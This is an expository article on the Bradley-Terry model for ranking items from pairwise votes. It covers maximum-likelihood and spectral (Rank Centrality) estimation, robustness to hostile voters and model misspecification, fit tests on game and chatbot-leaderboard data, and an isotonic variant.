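# Bradley-Terry rankings under a wrong model or hostile voters, and robust spectral alternatives

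## Turning pairwise votes into a ranking

Ranking from pairwise comparisons means ordering a set of items using only contests between two at a time, such as chess games, a shopper's choice between two products, or a reader's vote for the better of two answers. These votes usually contradict one another, and in a large collection most pairs are never compared. The usual solution to both problems is the Bradley-Terry (BT) model, which gives each item a single number and derives the odds of every possible contest from those numbers. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Many authors call it Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL), adding the name of the psychologist Duncan Luce. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys its uses, which range from tennis and video games to studies of dominance among vervet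 monkeys.

Two of the newer uses are in artificial intelligence. The first is training reward models, networks that score a language model's responses so that further training can push the language model towards higher-scoring ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard method, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses to a prompt and training minimises the negative BT log-likelihood of that choice. The second is ranking language models on public leaderboards. Visitors to the website Arena compare anonymous answers from two language models and vote for one, and the operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with a BT fit whose code it publishes.

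The gaps on that leaderboard are small. In the table for 16–22 November 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1520. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point gap means tenfold odds, a 7-point gap means the leader wins about 51% of direct votes against the runner-up. Even the model in 22nd place, with 1488 points, would win about 44% of votes against the leader. With gaps this small, the order is reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold fairly well.

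### The votes and the model

Suppose there are $n$ items, numbered 1 to $n$. Let $C_{ij}$ be the number of times item $i$ beat item $j$, and let $n_{ij} = C_{ij} + C_{ji}$ be the number of times the two met. The comparison matrix has entries $C_{ij}$. The comparison graph has one node per item and an edge between any two items that have met. An item's degree is its number of different opponents.

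Under the BT model each item has a positive weight $w_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

It is often easier to work with the score $\theta_i = \log w_i$. The same probability is then the logistic function of a difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

If items A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, then A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 4/5. In terms of odds, A is 2 to 1 against B, B is 2 to 1 against C, and A is 4 to 1 against C, because BT odds multiply along a chain. Most of the model's usefulness comes from this property, which lets us calculate the odds of A against C from the other two pairs, without any votes between A and C.

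The drawback of the BT model is its rigidity. A hundred items have 4,950 pairwise probabilities, which could in principle be anything, and the model has to reproduce all of them with 99 free numbers. There are 99 rather than 100 because only ratios of weights matter. Doubling every weight, or adding the same constant to every score, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Authors fix the scale by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero or the weights sum to one. Because only differences between scores matter, a leaderboard score of 1527 means nothing by itself.

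### The maximum-likelihood fit

The usual way to estimate the scores is to choose those that make the observed votes most probable, which means maximising

$$\ell = \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij} \log \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

Written in terms of the scores this function is concave, so it has no false summits to get stuck on. Setting its derivatives to zero gives one equation per item:

$$\sum_j C_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\, \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

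The left side is the number of votes item $i$ won, and the right side is the expected number given its schedule and the fitted weights. The fit therefore depends only on the schedule and each item's total wins. It ignores who beat whom, which is harmless if the model is true but loses information if it isn't.

Zermelo's algorithm solves these equations iteratively. Each pass divides item $i$'s wins by $\sum_j n_{ij}/(w_i + w_j)$ and uses the result as the item's new weight. Suppose each pair in the example meets 15 times and the results match the probabilities exactly, so that A beats B by 10 to 5, A beats C by 12 to 3, and B beats C by 10 to 5. The win totals are then 22, 15 and 8. If the weights start out equal, the ratio of A's weight to C's is 2.75 after the first pass, 3.50 after the second and 3.76 after the third, and it converges to 4.

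Zermelo's iteration can be slow on real data. Mark Newman's 2023 rearrangement of the same equations often converges much faster, but *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that this gain depends on updating the weights one after another. Updating them all at once can fail to converge. The Elo system used in chess is a related method that needs less computation. After each game, it moves the two players' scores a small step in the direction that increases the BT likelihood.

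For any of this to work the comparison graph has to be connected. If the items fall into two groups with no vote between them, one can add any constant to every score in one group and the observed votes remain exactly as probable as before, so nothing in the data settles which group is stronger. (Reward models escape this requirement, as Fang and colleagues point out, because they learn one scoring function for all texts instead of a separate number for each.)

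A connected graph still doesn't guarantee finite scores. When an item has won every vote, raising its score always makes the data more probable, so no finite score maximises the likelihood. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the scores are finite exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. In practice, people keep the scores finite with regularisation, for example by adding a small penalty on large scores.

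The choice of regularisation can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) ranked 83 drivers from the 2002 NASCAR season. P. J. Jones had entered only one race, too few to measure a driver's skill, and finished fourth. The paper's method ranked Jones first without regularisation and 11th with it, while a penalised maximum-likelihood fit ranked Jones 23rd.

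### Rank Centrality

The method that ranked the drivers is a form of spectral ranking, which takes scores from a leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the comparisons. Negahban, Oh and Shah named their version Rank Centrality, and much of the work on hostile voters starts from it.

Imagine a token that hops from item to item, always more willing to move from a loser to a winner. For each pair that has met, take the share of their votes that $j$ won, $C_{ji}/n_{ij}$. Divide it by $d_{\max}$, the largest degree in the comparison graph, and use the result as the probability that a token at $i$ hops to $j$:

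$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_{\max}} \cdot \frac{C_{ji}}{n_{ij}} \quad (i \neq j), \qquad P_{ii} = 1 - \sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij}.$$

Pairs that have never been compared get zero. Dividing by $d_{\max}$ keeps the probabilities of moving from any item to the others from adding up to more than one, and the token stays put with the remaining probability. Each item's score is the long-run share of time the token spends there. The vector of these shares is the stationary distribution, a left eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue 1.

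In the example every item has two opponents, so $d_{\max} = 2$. With enough votes for the shares to match the true probabilities, the hop from A to B has probability ½ × 1/3 = 1/6, and the whole matrix is:

| From \ to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (weight 4) | 11/15 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| B (weight 2) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C (weight 1) | 2/5 | 1/3 | 4/15 |

Suppose the token spends its time at A, B and C in the proportions 4, 2 and 1. The flow from A to B is 4 × 1/6 = 2/3, and the flow back is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Between A and C it is 2/5 each way, and between B and C it is 1/3 each way. Since the flow between each pair is equal in both directions, the proportions never change, and the stationary distribution is (4/7, 2/7, 1/7). The same holds for any BT weights, because the flow from $i$ to $j$ is proportional to $w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j)$, which stays the same when $i$ and $j$ are swapped.

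Multiplying any starting distribution by $P$ repeatedly until it settles gives the answer. In the example, an even start gives (0.489, 0.333, 0.178) after one step and (0.541, 0.307, 0.152) after two. The first result is the win totals 22, 15 and 8 divided by 45. So the first step counts wins, at least when every pair has met, and later steps add credit for beating strong opponents. This credit can separate teams with the same win rate. In one-day cricket in 2012, England and Scotland both won 60% of their matches, but unregularised Rank Centrality placed England third and Scotland twelfth of 16 teams.

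The divisor $d_{\max}$ has to be the same for every item. If one instead divides each item's hops by its own number of opponents, $d_i$, the flows balance at $w_i d_i$ rather than $w_i$, and an item gains simply by having met more opponents. An older method by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues divides that way, and in simulations by Negahban and colleagues its error didn't vanish no matter how many votes each pair received.

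The papers index the matrix in opposite ways, which matters when implementing the method from them. Negahban and colleagues let the entry for $i$ and $j$ be the share of votes that $j$ won. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) defines it as the share that $i$ won but gives the same transition formula. Taken literally, that version moves the token from winners to losers and returns weights proportional to $1/w_i$, which reverses the ranking. The intended walk is surely the one above, from loser to winner.

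Rank Centrality is closely related to the maximum-likelihood fit. Rearranging the likelihood equations gives the balance equations of a similar random walk, but its hop rates depend on the weights being estimated. An iterative procedure starts with equal weights, solves for the stationary distribution, uses the result to update the rates, and repeats. It converges to the maximum-likelihood fit. When all compared pairs have the same number of votes, the first round of this procedure is Rank Centrality.

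### How accurate the scores are

Papers on this topic often use two measures of error. The relative L2 error is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true weight vectors, divided by the length of the true vector, with both vectors first rescaled to sum to one. Kendall's tau compares only the order of the items. It is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones.

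In the example, an estimate of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a relative L2 error of 0.14 and a tau of 1, since the order is right. If an estimate gets A right but swaps the weights of B and C, the L2 error is 0.31 and tau falls to 1/3. The two measures can diverge much more on long rankings, because items with large weights dominate the L2 error. Scrambling the bottom half of a table, where the weights are tiny, would barely change the L2 error but would sharply lower tau.

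The guarantee that Negahban and colleagues prove concerns the L2 error. Suppose chance decides, with probability $p$ for each pair, whether the pair is compared at all; every compared pair gets $k$ independent votes; the votes follow the BT model exactly; and no weight is more than $b$ times another. Then, with probability at least $1 - 10n^{-C/8}$,

$$\text{relative L2 error} \;\le\; 8C\,b^{5/2} \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{knp}},$$

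provided that $np \ge 10C^2 \log n$ and $knp \ge 128\,C^2 b^5 \log n$. The constant $C$ trades confidence against tightness. The quantity $knp$ is roughly the number of votes each item takes part in, so quadrupling the votes halves the error. No method of any kind can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor, because the paper also proves a lower limit of order $1/\sqrt{knp}$.

The rate is useful, but the constants are too large for ordinary problem sizes. With 400 items, no value of $C$ both satisfies the condition on $np$ and leaves the stated probability above zero. Rank Centrality still did very well in the paper's simulations, which used 400 items. With about 60 opponents per item, 32 votes per pair and a tenfold range of weights, its error was almost indistinguishable from that of the maximum-likelihood fit, and both matched the Cramér-Rao bound, a theoretical lower limit for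 unbiased estimators. It was also about ten times faster to compute than the maximum-likelihood fit. So if the votes are honest BT votes on randomly chosen pairs, there is little to gain from a more sophisticated method.

A small L2 error can still hide a large error on one item, because it averages over all of them. In *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017) removed the logarithm from the L2 bound and showed that the largest error on any single weight, relative to the largest weight, also shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/(knp)}$ when the range of weights is fixed. The number of votes needed to identify the top $K$ items exactly is on the order of $n \log n$ divided by the squared gap between the $K$th and the next weight, with the gap measured as a fraction of the largest weight. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of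 votes needed. They also explain that $p$ can't fall much below $\log n/n$ because a random graph would then almost certainly leave some item with no opponents. For 1,000 items, this threshold is about seven opponents each.

### Three ways the assumptions fail

These results assume that pairs are chosen at random, that every voter is honest, and that the win probabilities follow the BT model. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and the remedies have little in common.

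Uneven choice of pairs is the mildest failure as long as the other two assumptions hold. A second theorem by Negahban and colleagues covers any connected graph. Its error bound grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest degree and shrinks as the graph's spectral gap grows. The spectral gap measures how quickly a random walk on the graph becomes independent of its starting point. If two dense clusters are joined by only a handful of comparisons, the gap is tiny and the clusters' relative position will be poorly known. More votes still fix the problem, but it may take many.

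Real platforms choose pairs unevenly. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page last updated in April 2026, the site typically draws public models with equal probability but shows new and leading ones more often, and it reweights the votes in the regression so that the scores "remain unbiased". Reweighting can correct for how often two models were compared, but it can't supply votes between models that were never on the site together. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere and several universities and institutes, found that Arena had retired many models without notice and argued that these retirements made the rankings less reliable.

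When votes are corrupted, a true set of BT scores still exists, but some of the votes don't come from it. Datar and colleagues suppose that $F$ of the $K$ voters are Byzantine, meaning that they know the true scores and the algorithm, see the honest votes, and can collude and vote however they like. Collecting more votes from the same population doesn't help, because hostile votes increase along with honest ones, and a fixed fraction of Byzantine voters is enough to make Rank Centrality fail.

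Under misspecification, no set of scores reproduces the true win probabilities, even if every voter is honest and every pair meets equally often. The fit therefore has no true scores to converge to, and the scores it does converge to can depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the maximum-likelihood fit gives all three the same score. If A against B gets ten times as many votes as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A above B, even though the win probabilities are unchanged.

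The severity of a misspecification depends on how much order remains among the items, and two conditions mark the main levels. Let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that $i$ beats $j$. The first condition, weak stochastic transitivity, holds if the items can be ranked so that $p_{ij} \ge 1/2$ whenever $i$ is above $j$. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) describes this as one of the least restrictive notions of transitivity and warns that BT results can be difficult to interpret without it. The cycle just described violates it because no ranking of A, B and C can agree with all three majorities.

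Strong stochastic transitivity holds if the items can be ordered so that a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. Many papers instead require that if $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least 1/2, then $p_{ik}$ is at least as large as the larger of them. *To stay discovered* (2018) includes a proof that the two definitions are equivalent, because its authors could not find one in print. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. This case is weakly transitive, because the order A, B, C agrees with every majority, but it is not strongly transitive, because B does better against C than A does. Under BT, odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and for B over C would make A an 81 to 1 favourite over C.

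Every BT model is strongly transitive, since a larger $w_i$ raises $w_i/(w_i + w_k)$ whatever the opponent. The converse fails badly. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives a counterexample with four cars, numbered from best to worst in both comfort and fuel economy. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise leans towards the more comfortable one. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 always beats car 4.

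Suppose scores did explain this, with win probability a non-decreasing function of the score difference. Because 6/8 exceeds 5/8, the gap between cars 1 and 2 must be larger than the gap between 3 and 4. Rearranging this inequality shows that the gap between 1 and 3 must be larger than the gap between 2 and 4. Car 1 should then beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but the probabilities are 7/8 and 1. The argument assumes only that the function is non-decreasing, so replacing the logistic curve with another such curve wouldn't help. Any choice that depends on two qualities at once can produce the same contradiction. Shah and colleagues cite psychological experiments that have often rejected score models but not strong transitivity.

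Shah and colleagues prove that one can estimate a full table of strongly transitive probabilities almost as accurately as a table generated by scores. However, the estimator that achieves this has to search over all possible orders, so it is impractical for large $n$. Under weak transitivity alone, the worst-case error in the estimated probabilities is nearly as bad as with no assumption at all.

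## Testing whether the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model

The simplest check of the BT model needs only three items that have all met each other. Under BT the log-odds of $i$ beating $j$ equal $\theta_i - \theta_j$, so the log-odds around a loop cancel:

$$(\theta_A - \theta_B) + (\theta_B - \theta_C) + (\theta_C - \theta_A) = 0.$$

Suppose A beats B in 70% of votes and B beats C in 70%. The odds are 7 to 3 both times, so BT predicts odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, or a win rate of 84.5%. If A actually beats C only 70% of the time, the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.85 instead of zero, and no set of scores can reproduce all three rates. The rates still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so checking only for that would miss the problem.

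Chance will also keep the sum from being exactly zero. A log-odds estimated from $m$ votes has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}$. With 100 votes on each pair, the loop sum in the example has a standard error of 0.38, so the sum of 0.85 is about 2.2 standard errors from zero. With 50 votes per pair, it would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero, which could easily be due to chance. A leaderboard of 100 models has 161,700 loops of three, and about 8,000 of them would cross the usual 5% threshold even if BT were exactly true. Single loops are useful for finding where the model fails, but a test of the whole table has to combine them.

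### Separating scores from cycles

For $n$ items, there are $n(n-1)/2$ win probabilities, but BT has only $n-1$ free scores. The difference, $(n-1)(n-2)/2$, is the number of independent loops in the comparison graph, each of which can be used to test BT. For 100 items, there are 4,851 independent loops. If only $m$ pairs have met and the graph is connected, there are $m-(n-1)$. If the graph has no loops, BT can fit any win rates. Makur and Singh (2024) point out in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* that votes can only test the model on pairs that have met.

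*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) gives a way to examine all the loops together. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the observed log-odds of $i$ over $j$, and choose scores $s_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \bigl(Y_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)\bigr)^2.$$

The fitted differences $s_i - s_j$, called the gradient flow, are the part of the data that scores can explain. The residuals are purely cyclic. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total. The larger the residuals, the less well any single ranking can represent the data.

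In the 70% example, the best-fitting scores are 0.565, 0 and −0.565. They leave a log-odds residual of 0.282 on each pair, and the residuals all run in the same direction around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. The scores account for eight ninths of the sum of squared log-odds, and this cycle accounts for the other ninth. In the previous section's example, where three items beat each other in a circle, the cycle accounts for the whole sum.

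The Hodge decomposition also divides the cyclic part in two. Curl flows run around triangles, while harmonic flows run around longer loops that triangles can't fill in, for example when A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but nobody has compared A with C or B with D. A large curl part suggests local inconsistency, and a large harmonic part suggests global inconsistency. According to *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017), the harmonic part vanishes when the network of compared triangles has no holes. There are never holes if every pair has been compared.

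The cyclic share measures departures from BT, not the share of voters with circular preferences. The 70% example has a cyclic part even though no majority runs in a circle, because the calculation uses log-odds. Noise also produces a cyclic part. If every pair has plenty of votes, a test can weight each squared leftover by its precision and compare the total with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom per independent loop. On most large platforms, though, many pairs have one vote or none, and a single vote gives infinite observed log-odds.

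### A likelihood-ratio test on eight datasets

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, avoid estimating each pair separately. They split the games at random into two halves and fit BT scores on the first half. On the second half they fit BT twice, once in the ordinary way and once with two extra features per game computed from the first half. If BT is true, the scores already contain everything relevant to the result, so the extra features can't help except by chance. The test statistic is

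$$\Lambda = 2\,(\text{loss without the features} - \text{loss with them}),$$

where the loss is the negative log-likelihood on the second half. Under BT, $\Lambda$ roughly follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. Tang and colleagues stretch that distribution by a factor of 1.25, because the usual theory is too optimistic when a model has many parameters. They also swap the listed order of the players in a random half of the games, so that a first-move advantage can't cause a rejection.

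| Dataset | Players | Games | Games per player | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 5,013 | 124,948 | 50 | below $10^{-10}$ |
| Chess | 184,920 | 11,595,431 | 125 | below $10^{-10}$ |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 190,230 | 53 | below $10^{-4}$ |
| Scrabble | 15,374 | 1,542,642 | 201 | below $10^{-10}$ |
| StarCraft | 22,056 | 427,042 | 39 | below $10^{-10}$ |
| Go | 426,105 | 12,876,823 | 60 | below $10^{-10}$ |
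| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 1,493,621 | 23,157 | 0.001 |
| Hearthstone | 27 | 62,453 | 4,626 | below $10^{-4}$ |

Renju is a five-in-a-row board game, the "players" in the card game Hearthstone are types of deck, and Chatbot Arena is the former name of Arena. The published test rejects BT in all eight datasets, but it uses different features for the last two. For the first six, the features are the two players' scores from the first half. With those features, the test did not reject BT on Chatbot Arena or Hearthstone, so Tang and colleagues designed another pair for dense data. They fitted two numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, to each item and used the products $u_i v_j$ and $u_j v_i$, which can represent a particular advantage of one item over another.

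The first pair of features seems flawed. The difference between the two players' first-half scores adds nothing, because the free scores in the second fit can absorb it. That leaves only the sum of the two scores. Swapping the players flips the result but doesn't change the sum, so once the listed order is random, the sum can't help predict the winner, whether or not BT holds. This version of the test should therefore reject no more often than chance, which fits its failure to reject on the two small, dense datasets. The huge statistics elsewhere, such as 2,020 for chess, may come from the numerical fitting, since large online databases contain many players with only wins or only losses, whose scores have no finite best value.

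The product features don't have this weakness, because $u_i v_j - u_j v_i$ changes sign when the players swap. A second test in the paper's appendix, designed for adaptive matchmaking, uses each player's running Elo rating before the game as a feature. At the faster of two learning rates, it rejects BT in all eight datasets, with p-values below $10^{-10}$. Fixed scores can't account for a running rating, so this test is sensitive to skills that change over time. Its rejections are therefore evidence against BT with constant scores, but they don't distinguish drift from cycles. The test's theory also assumes many games per player, which suits Chatbot Arena much better than chess. The case against BT is probably strongest for Chatbot Arena, although the p-value of 0.001 is a little too low because it comes from a second set of features, tried after the first one failed.

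The measured misfit on Chatbot Arena is small. The published test statistic is 73.1, and the second half of the data has about 747,000 votes, so the extra features improved the loss by about 0.00005 per vote. (The published p-value would correspond to an even smaller improvement.) Correcting every predicted win rate by about half a percentage point would give the same gain. The features capture only one kind of misfit, so the total could be larger. The smallest error that a test can detect shrinks like one over the square root of the number of votes, so with a million votes almost any real dataset will fail, and the p-value is a poor guide to whether the failure matters. With only a few hundred votes, passing the test is weak evidence that BT is right.

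### Measuring the distance from BT

A more informative approach is to estimate how far the win probabilities are from the nearest BT table. Makur and Singh (2025) do this in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, which covers BT and other models that turn a score gap into a win probability. They fit scores on half of the votes. In the other half, suppose $i$ beat $j$ in $Z_{ij}$ of $k_{ij}$ votes, and let $\hat F_{ij}$ be the fitted probability. The test statistic is

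$$T = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \left( \frac{Z_{ij}(Z_{ij}-1)}{k_{ij}(k_{ij}-1)} - 2\hat F_{ij}\frac{Z_{ij}}{k_{ij}} + \hat F_{ij}^2 \right).$$

This is almost the squared gap between the observed share and the fitted probability. The first term replaces the squared share, which noise makes too large on average. If the true and fitted probabilities are both 70% and the pair has ten votes, the squared gap averages 0.021 even though the model is perfect. The replacement averages exactly $p_{ij}^2$, which removes this bias. A pair needs at least two votes in the second half to count.

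Pooling the pairs makes the test much more sensitive than testing any one pair alone. If each pair of the $n$ items has $k$ votes, the smallest typical deviation that the test can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. Makur and Singh prove that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The error in one pair's observed share is on the order of $1/\sqrt{k}$, so with 100 items the pooled test can detect deviations roughly ten times smaller than those visible in a single pair, ignoring constants.

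Those constants are unknown, so in practice one sets the rejection threshold by simulation. The simplest way is to generate many BT datasets with the same number of votes on each pair, compute $T$ for each, and take the 95th percentile. Makur and Singh's earlier paper also has a method that works directly on the observed votes. It starts at a random item, follows randomly chosen votes from loser to winner until the path returns to its start, and then reverses every result on that loop. Under BT a loop and its reverse are equally probable, so after many reversals the data look like something BT could have produced. In the 70% example, however, the loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, while its reverse has probability 0.063.

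The earlier paper applied its version of the test, which uses Rank Centrality, to two sports. For eight cricket teams between 1999 and 2017, the statistic exceeded the threshold over most time spans, at least partly because home teams had a large advantage. For fifteen American football teams between 2001 and 2016, BT fitted well over short spans but not over long ones, presumably because the teams changed. Instead of giving up on scores in such cases, one can add a home-advantage term or fit a shorter period, and then test again.

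On chatbot votes, the result depends on how many chatbots one includes. Makur and Singh took the chatbots with the most data, varying the number from 5 to 21, and repeated the random split many times. With few chatbots, about 10% of the splits exceeded the 95% threshold, close to the 5% expected if BT were true. With 21, about 60% did. They suggest ranking chatbots in groups of about nine, but the case for that number isn't strong. The test becomes more powerful as chatbots are added, so more rejections don't necessarily mean a worse fit. They also recorded which response appeared first, so some of the misfit could come from voters favouring one position. Replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's Gaussian one gave much the same results.

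### Predicting results with the wrong model

Even when BT is wrong, a richer model often predicts no better on the data that platforms actually have. Tang and colleagues compared five rating systems by having each one predict every game from the games before it. Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill rank players by a single number, although Glicko and TrueSkill also track how uncertain that number is, and TrueSkill uses a Gaussian curve. Elo2k gives each player two vectors, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and predicts from $u_i \cdot v_j - u_j \cdot v_i$, which allows cycles. With vectors of length four, each player has eight numbers. Pairwise uses each pair's own record, pulled towards 50% by ten imaginary games.

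The table gives Elo's average log-loss per game, followed by each other system's difference from it. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.693. Tang and colleagues did not report Pairwise results for chess or Go.

| Dataset | Elo's loss | Glicko vs Elo | TrueSkill vs Elo | Elo2k vs Elo | Pairwise vs Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 0.6039 | +0.0061 | −0.0044 | +0.0070 | +0.0649 |
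| Chess | 0.6391 | −0.0042 | −0.0083 | −0.0004 | – |
| Tennis | 0.6242 | −0.0010 | −0.0033 | +0.0123 | +0.0578 |
| Scrabble | 0.6730 | +0.0036 | +0.0026 | +0.0057 | +0.0164 |
| StarCraft | 0.5713 | −0.0024 | +0.0115 | +0.0119 | +0.1040 |
| Go | 0.6443 | −0.0068 | −0.0122 | −0.0071 | – |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | −0.0005 | +0.0004 | +0.0004 | +0.0012 |
| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | −0.0005 | −0.0004 | −0.0051 | −0.0045 |

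A single-number system had the lowest loss everywhere except Hearthstone, but it was not always plain Elo. Elo2k beat plain Elo narrowly on chess and more clearly on Go.

A system's total loss has two parts. The first is the loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight, which measures how wrong the model is. The second is regret, the extra loss from having to learn those parameters game by game. A richer model reduces the first part and usually increases the second. Each Elo update is a step of gradient descent on a convex function, so a standard theorem bounds Elo's average regret over $T$ games by a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$, where $N$ is the number of players. The bound holds even if the results don't follow the Bradley-Terry model and skills change. Elo2k has no such guarantee because its loss isn't convex.

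The theorem explains the direction of the effect but not its size. With the paper's constants, the bound for renju is above 4, while blind guessing has a loss of only 0.693. The scarcity of data is a more persuasive explanation. Renju's 5,013 players form about 12.6 million pairs, with roughly one game for every hundred pairs, so Pairwise has almost no data to learn from.

Simulations by Tang and colleagues support this account. They generated 100,000 games from tables of win probabilities that were transitive but violated BT. With 1,000 players, Elo did well because more complex systems, such as Elo2k and Pairwise, had too few games to learn from. With 100 players, either of those two could outperform Elo. When skills drifted and players met opponents of similar rating, Elo still performed reasonably, but Elo2k became much worse.

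Richer models do better when there are many games per player and a single score misses something substantial. Besides Hearthstone, Elo2k did better than Elo on matches between versions of AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, and on one version of Blotto, a game of dividing troops between battlefields. It also did better on a collection of chess variants and on Go once Tang and colleagues kept only very active players. More than one number is useful for the chess variants because someone can be good at one variant and poor at another. The paper defines the sparse regime as roughly fewer than 1,000 games for each player in the dataset.

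Chatbot Arena is well past that point, yet Elo2k gained nothing there. Even with the best parameters in hindsight, its loss was very close to BT's. This is better evidence than a p-value that BT is a reasonable summary of those votes. But average loss is not very sensitive to mistakes in close ranks. Treating a 7-point gap at the top of the leaderboard as a tie would raise the loss by only about 0.0002 per vote between those two models, half the difference between Elo and Elo2k in the table. So we can't use BT's predictive accuracy to work out what its fitted order means when the model is wrong.

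### Learning the curve from the data

Some departures from BT can be modeled with one score per item by changing the curve that maps score gap to win probability. In the 70% example, the stronger item in every pair wins 70% of the time, so a curve that equals 70% for every positive gap fits exactly. Yamasaki's *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) introduces the isotonic Bradley-Terry model, which learns the curve from score gap to win probability from the votes.

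The method starts with an ordinary BT fit. It then sorts the pairs by score gap and uses the pool-adjacent-violators procedure to find the non-decreasing curve closest to their observed win rates. If pairs with gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 have win rates of 60%, 55% and 80%, the first two are in the wrong order, so the procedure replaces both with their average, 57.5%. Next the method refits the scores using the new curve, and it can repeat these two steps. The fit to the training data never gets worse, but refitting the scores is no longer a convex problem, so the method may not find the best scores.

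The new curve can have flat stretches, so two items with different scores may have a predicted win rate of exactly 50%, which is a tie. Yamasaki therefore ranks items by their average predicted win rate against all the others instead of by score. The fitted probability of a result can also be exactly zero, and the log-loss is infinite if that result occurs. Yamasaki's main experiments use squared error to avoid this.

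In simulations whose true curve had heavier tails than the logistic, the isotonic model improved Kendall's tau in most cases, typically by about 0.01. Predictions also improved in many cases, usually after a single update of the curve. Further updates tended to overfit, so Yamasaki recommends choosing the number of updates by cross-validation. Some of the improvement is unrelated to correcting the curve. With very little data, ordinary BT produces extreme scores, and the learned curve makes the resulting predictions less extreme. Some of the gain in tau also seems to come from declaring ties where the order is uncertain.

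The results on real sports were similar. For the 2024/25 Premier League and the 2025 baseball season, predictions improved mainly when a small share of the data was used for training. For the 2025 men's tennis tour, where only 2,522 of 104,196 possible pairs of players had met, predictions improved over a wider range of training shares. The ranking of held-out pairs improved in most cases for all three sports.

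The isotonic model still gives each item one score, so it can't represent three items that beat each other in a circle. It also can't represent the four cars from the previous section, whose win probabilities contradict every non-decreasing curve. Those cases need more than one number per item, and enough votes to estimate those numbers.

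## Reading the order when the model is wrong

Suppose that no set of BT scores can produce the true win probabilities $p_{ij}$, and that there are so many votes that chance no longer matters. The maximum-likelihood fit still settles on definite scores. If a share $q_{ij}$ of all votes goes to the pair $i$ and $j$, those scores minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\Bigl[p_{ij}\log \sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j) + p_{ji}\log \sigma(\theta_j-\theta_i)\Bigr],$$

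where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the average log-loss per vote, so the fit is the BT table that best predicts the votes, and each pair counts in proportion to how often voters compare it. True BT scores would minimise the loss on every pair at once, but when there are none, the pairing determines where the errors fall.

### Equal pairing gives the order of average win rates

If every pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted order has a simple meaning. Setting the derivatives of $L$ to zero gives the likelihood equations from the first section, with true probabilities in place of vote counts. The $q_{ij}$ are all equal and cancel, leaving

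$$\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) \quad \text{for every item } i.$$

Now add 1/2 to both sides, as if each item also met itself and won half the time. Since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, the right side becomes $f(\theta_i)$, where

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma(x - \theta_j).$$

Because the function $f$ is strictly increasing and the same for every item, $\theta_i$ is greater than $\theta_k$ exactly when $i$ has the higher sum of win probabilities. The fitted scores therefore rank items by average win rate (the Borda order), whether or not BT is true.

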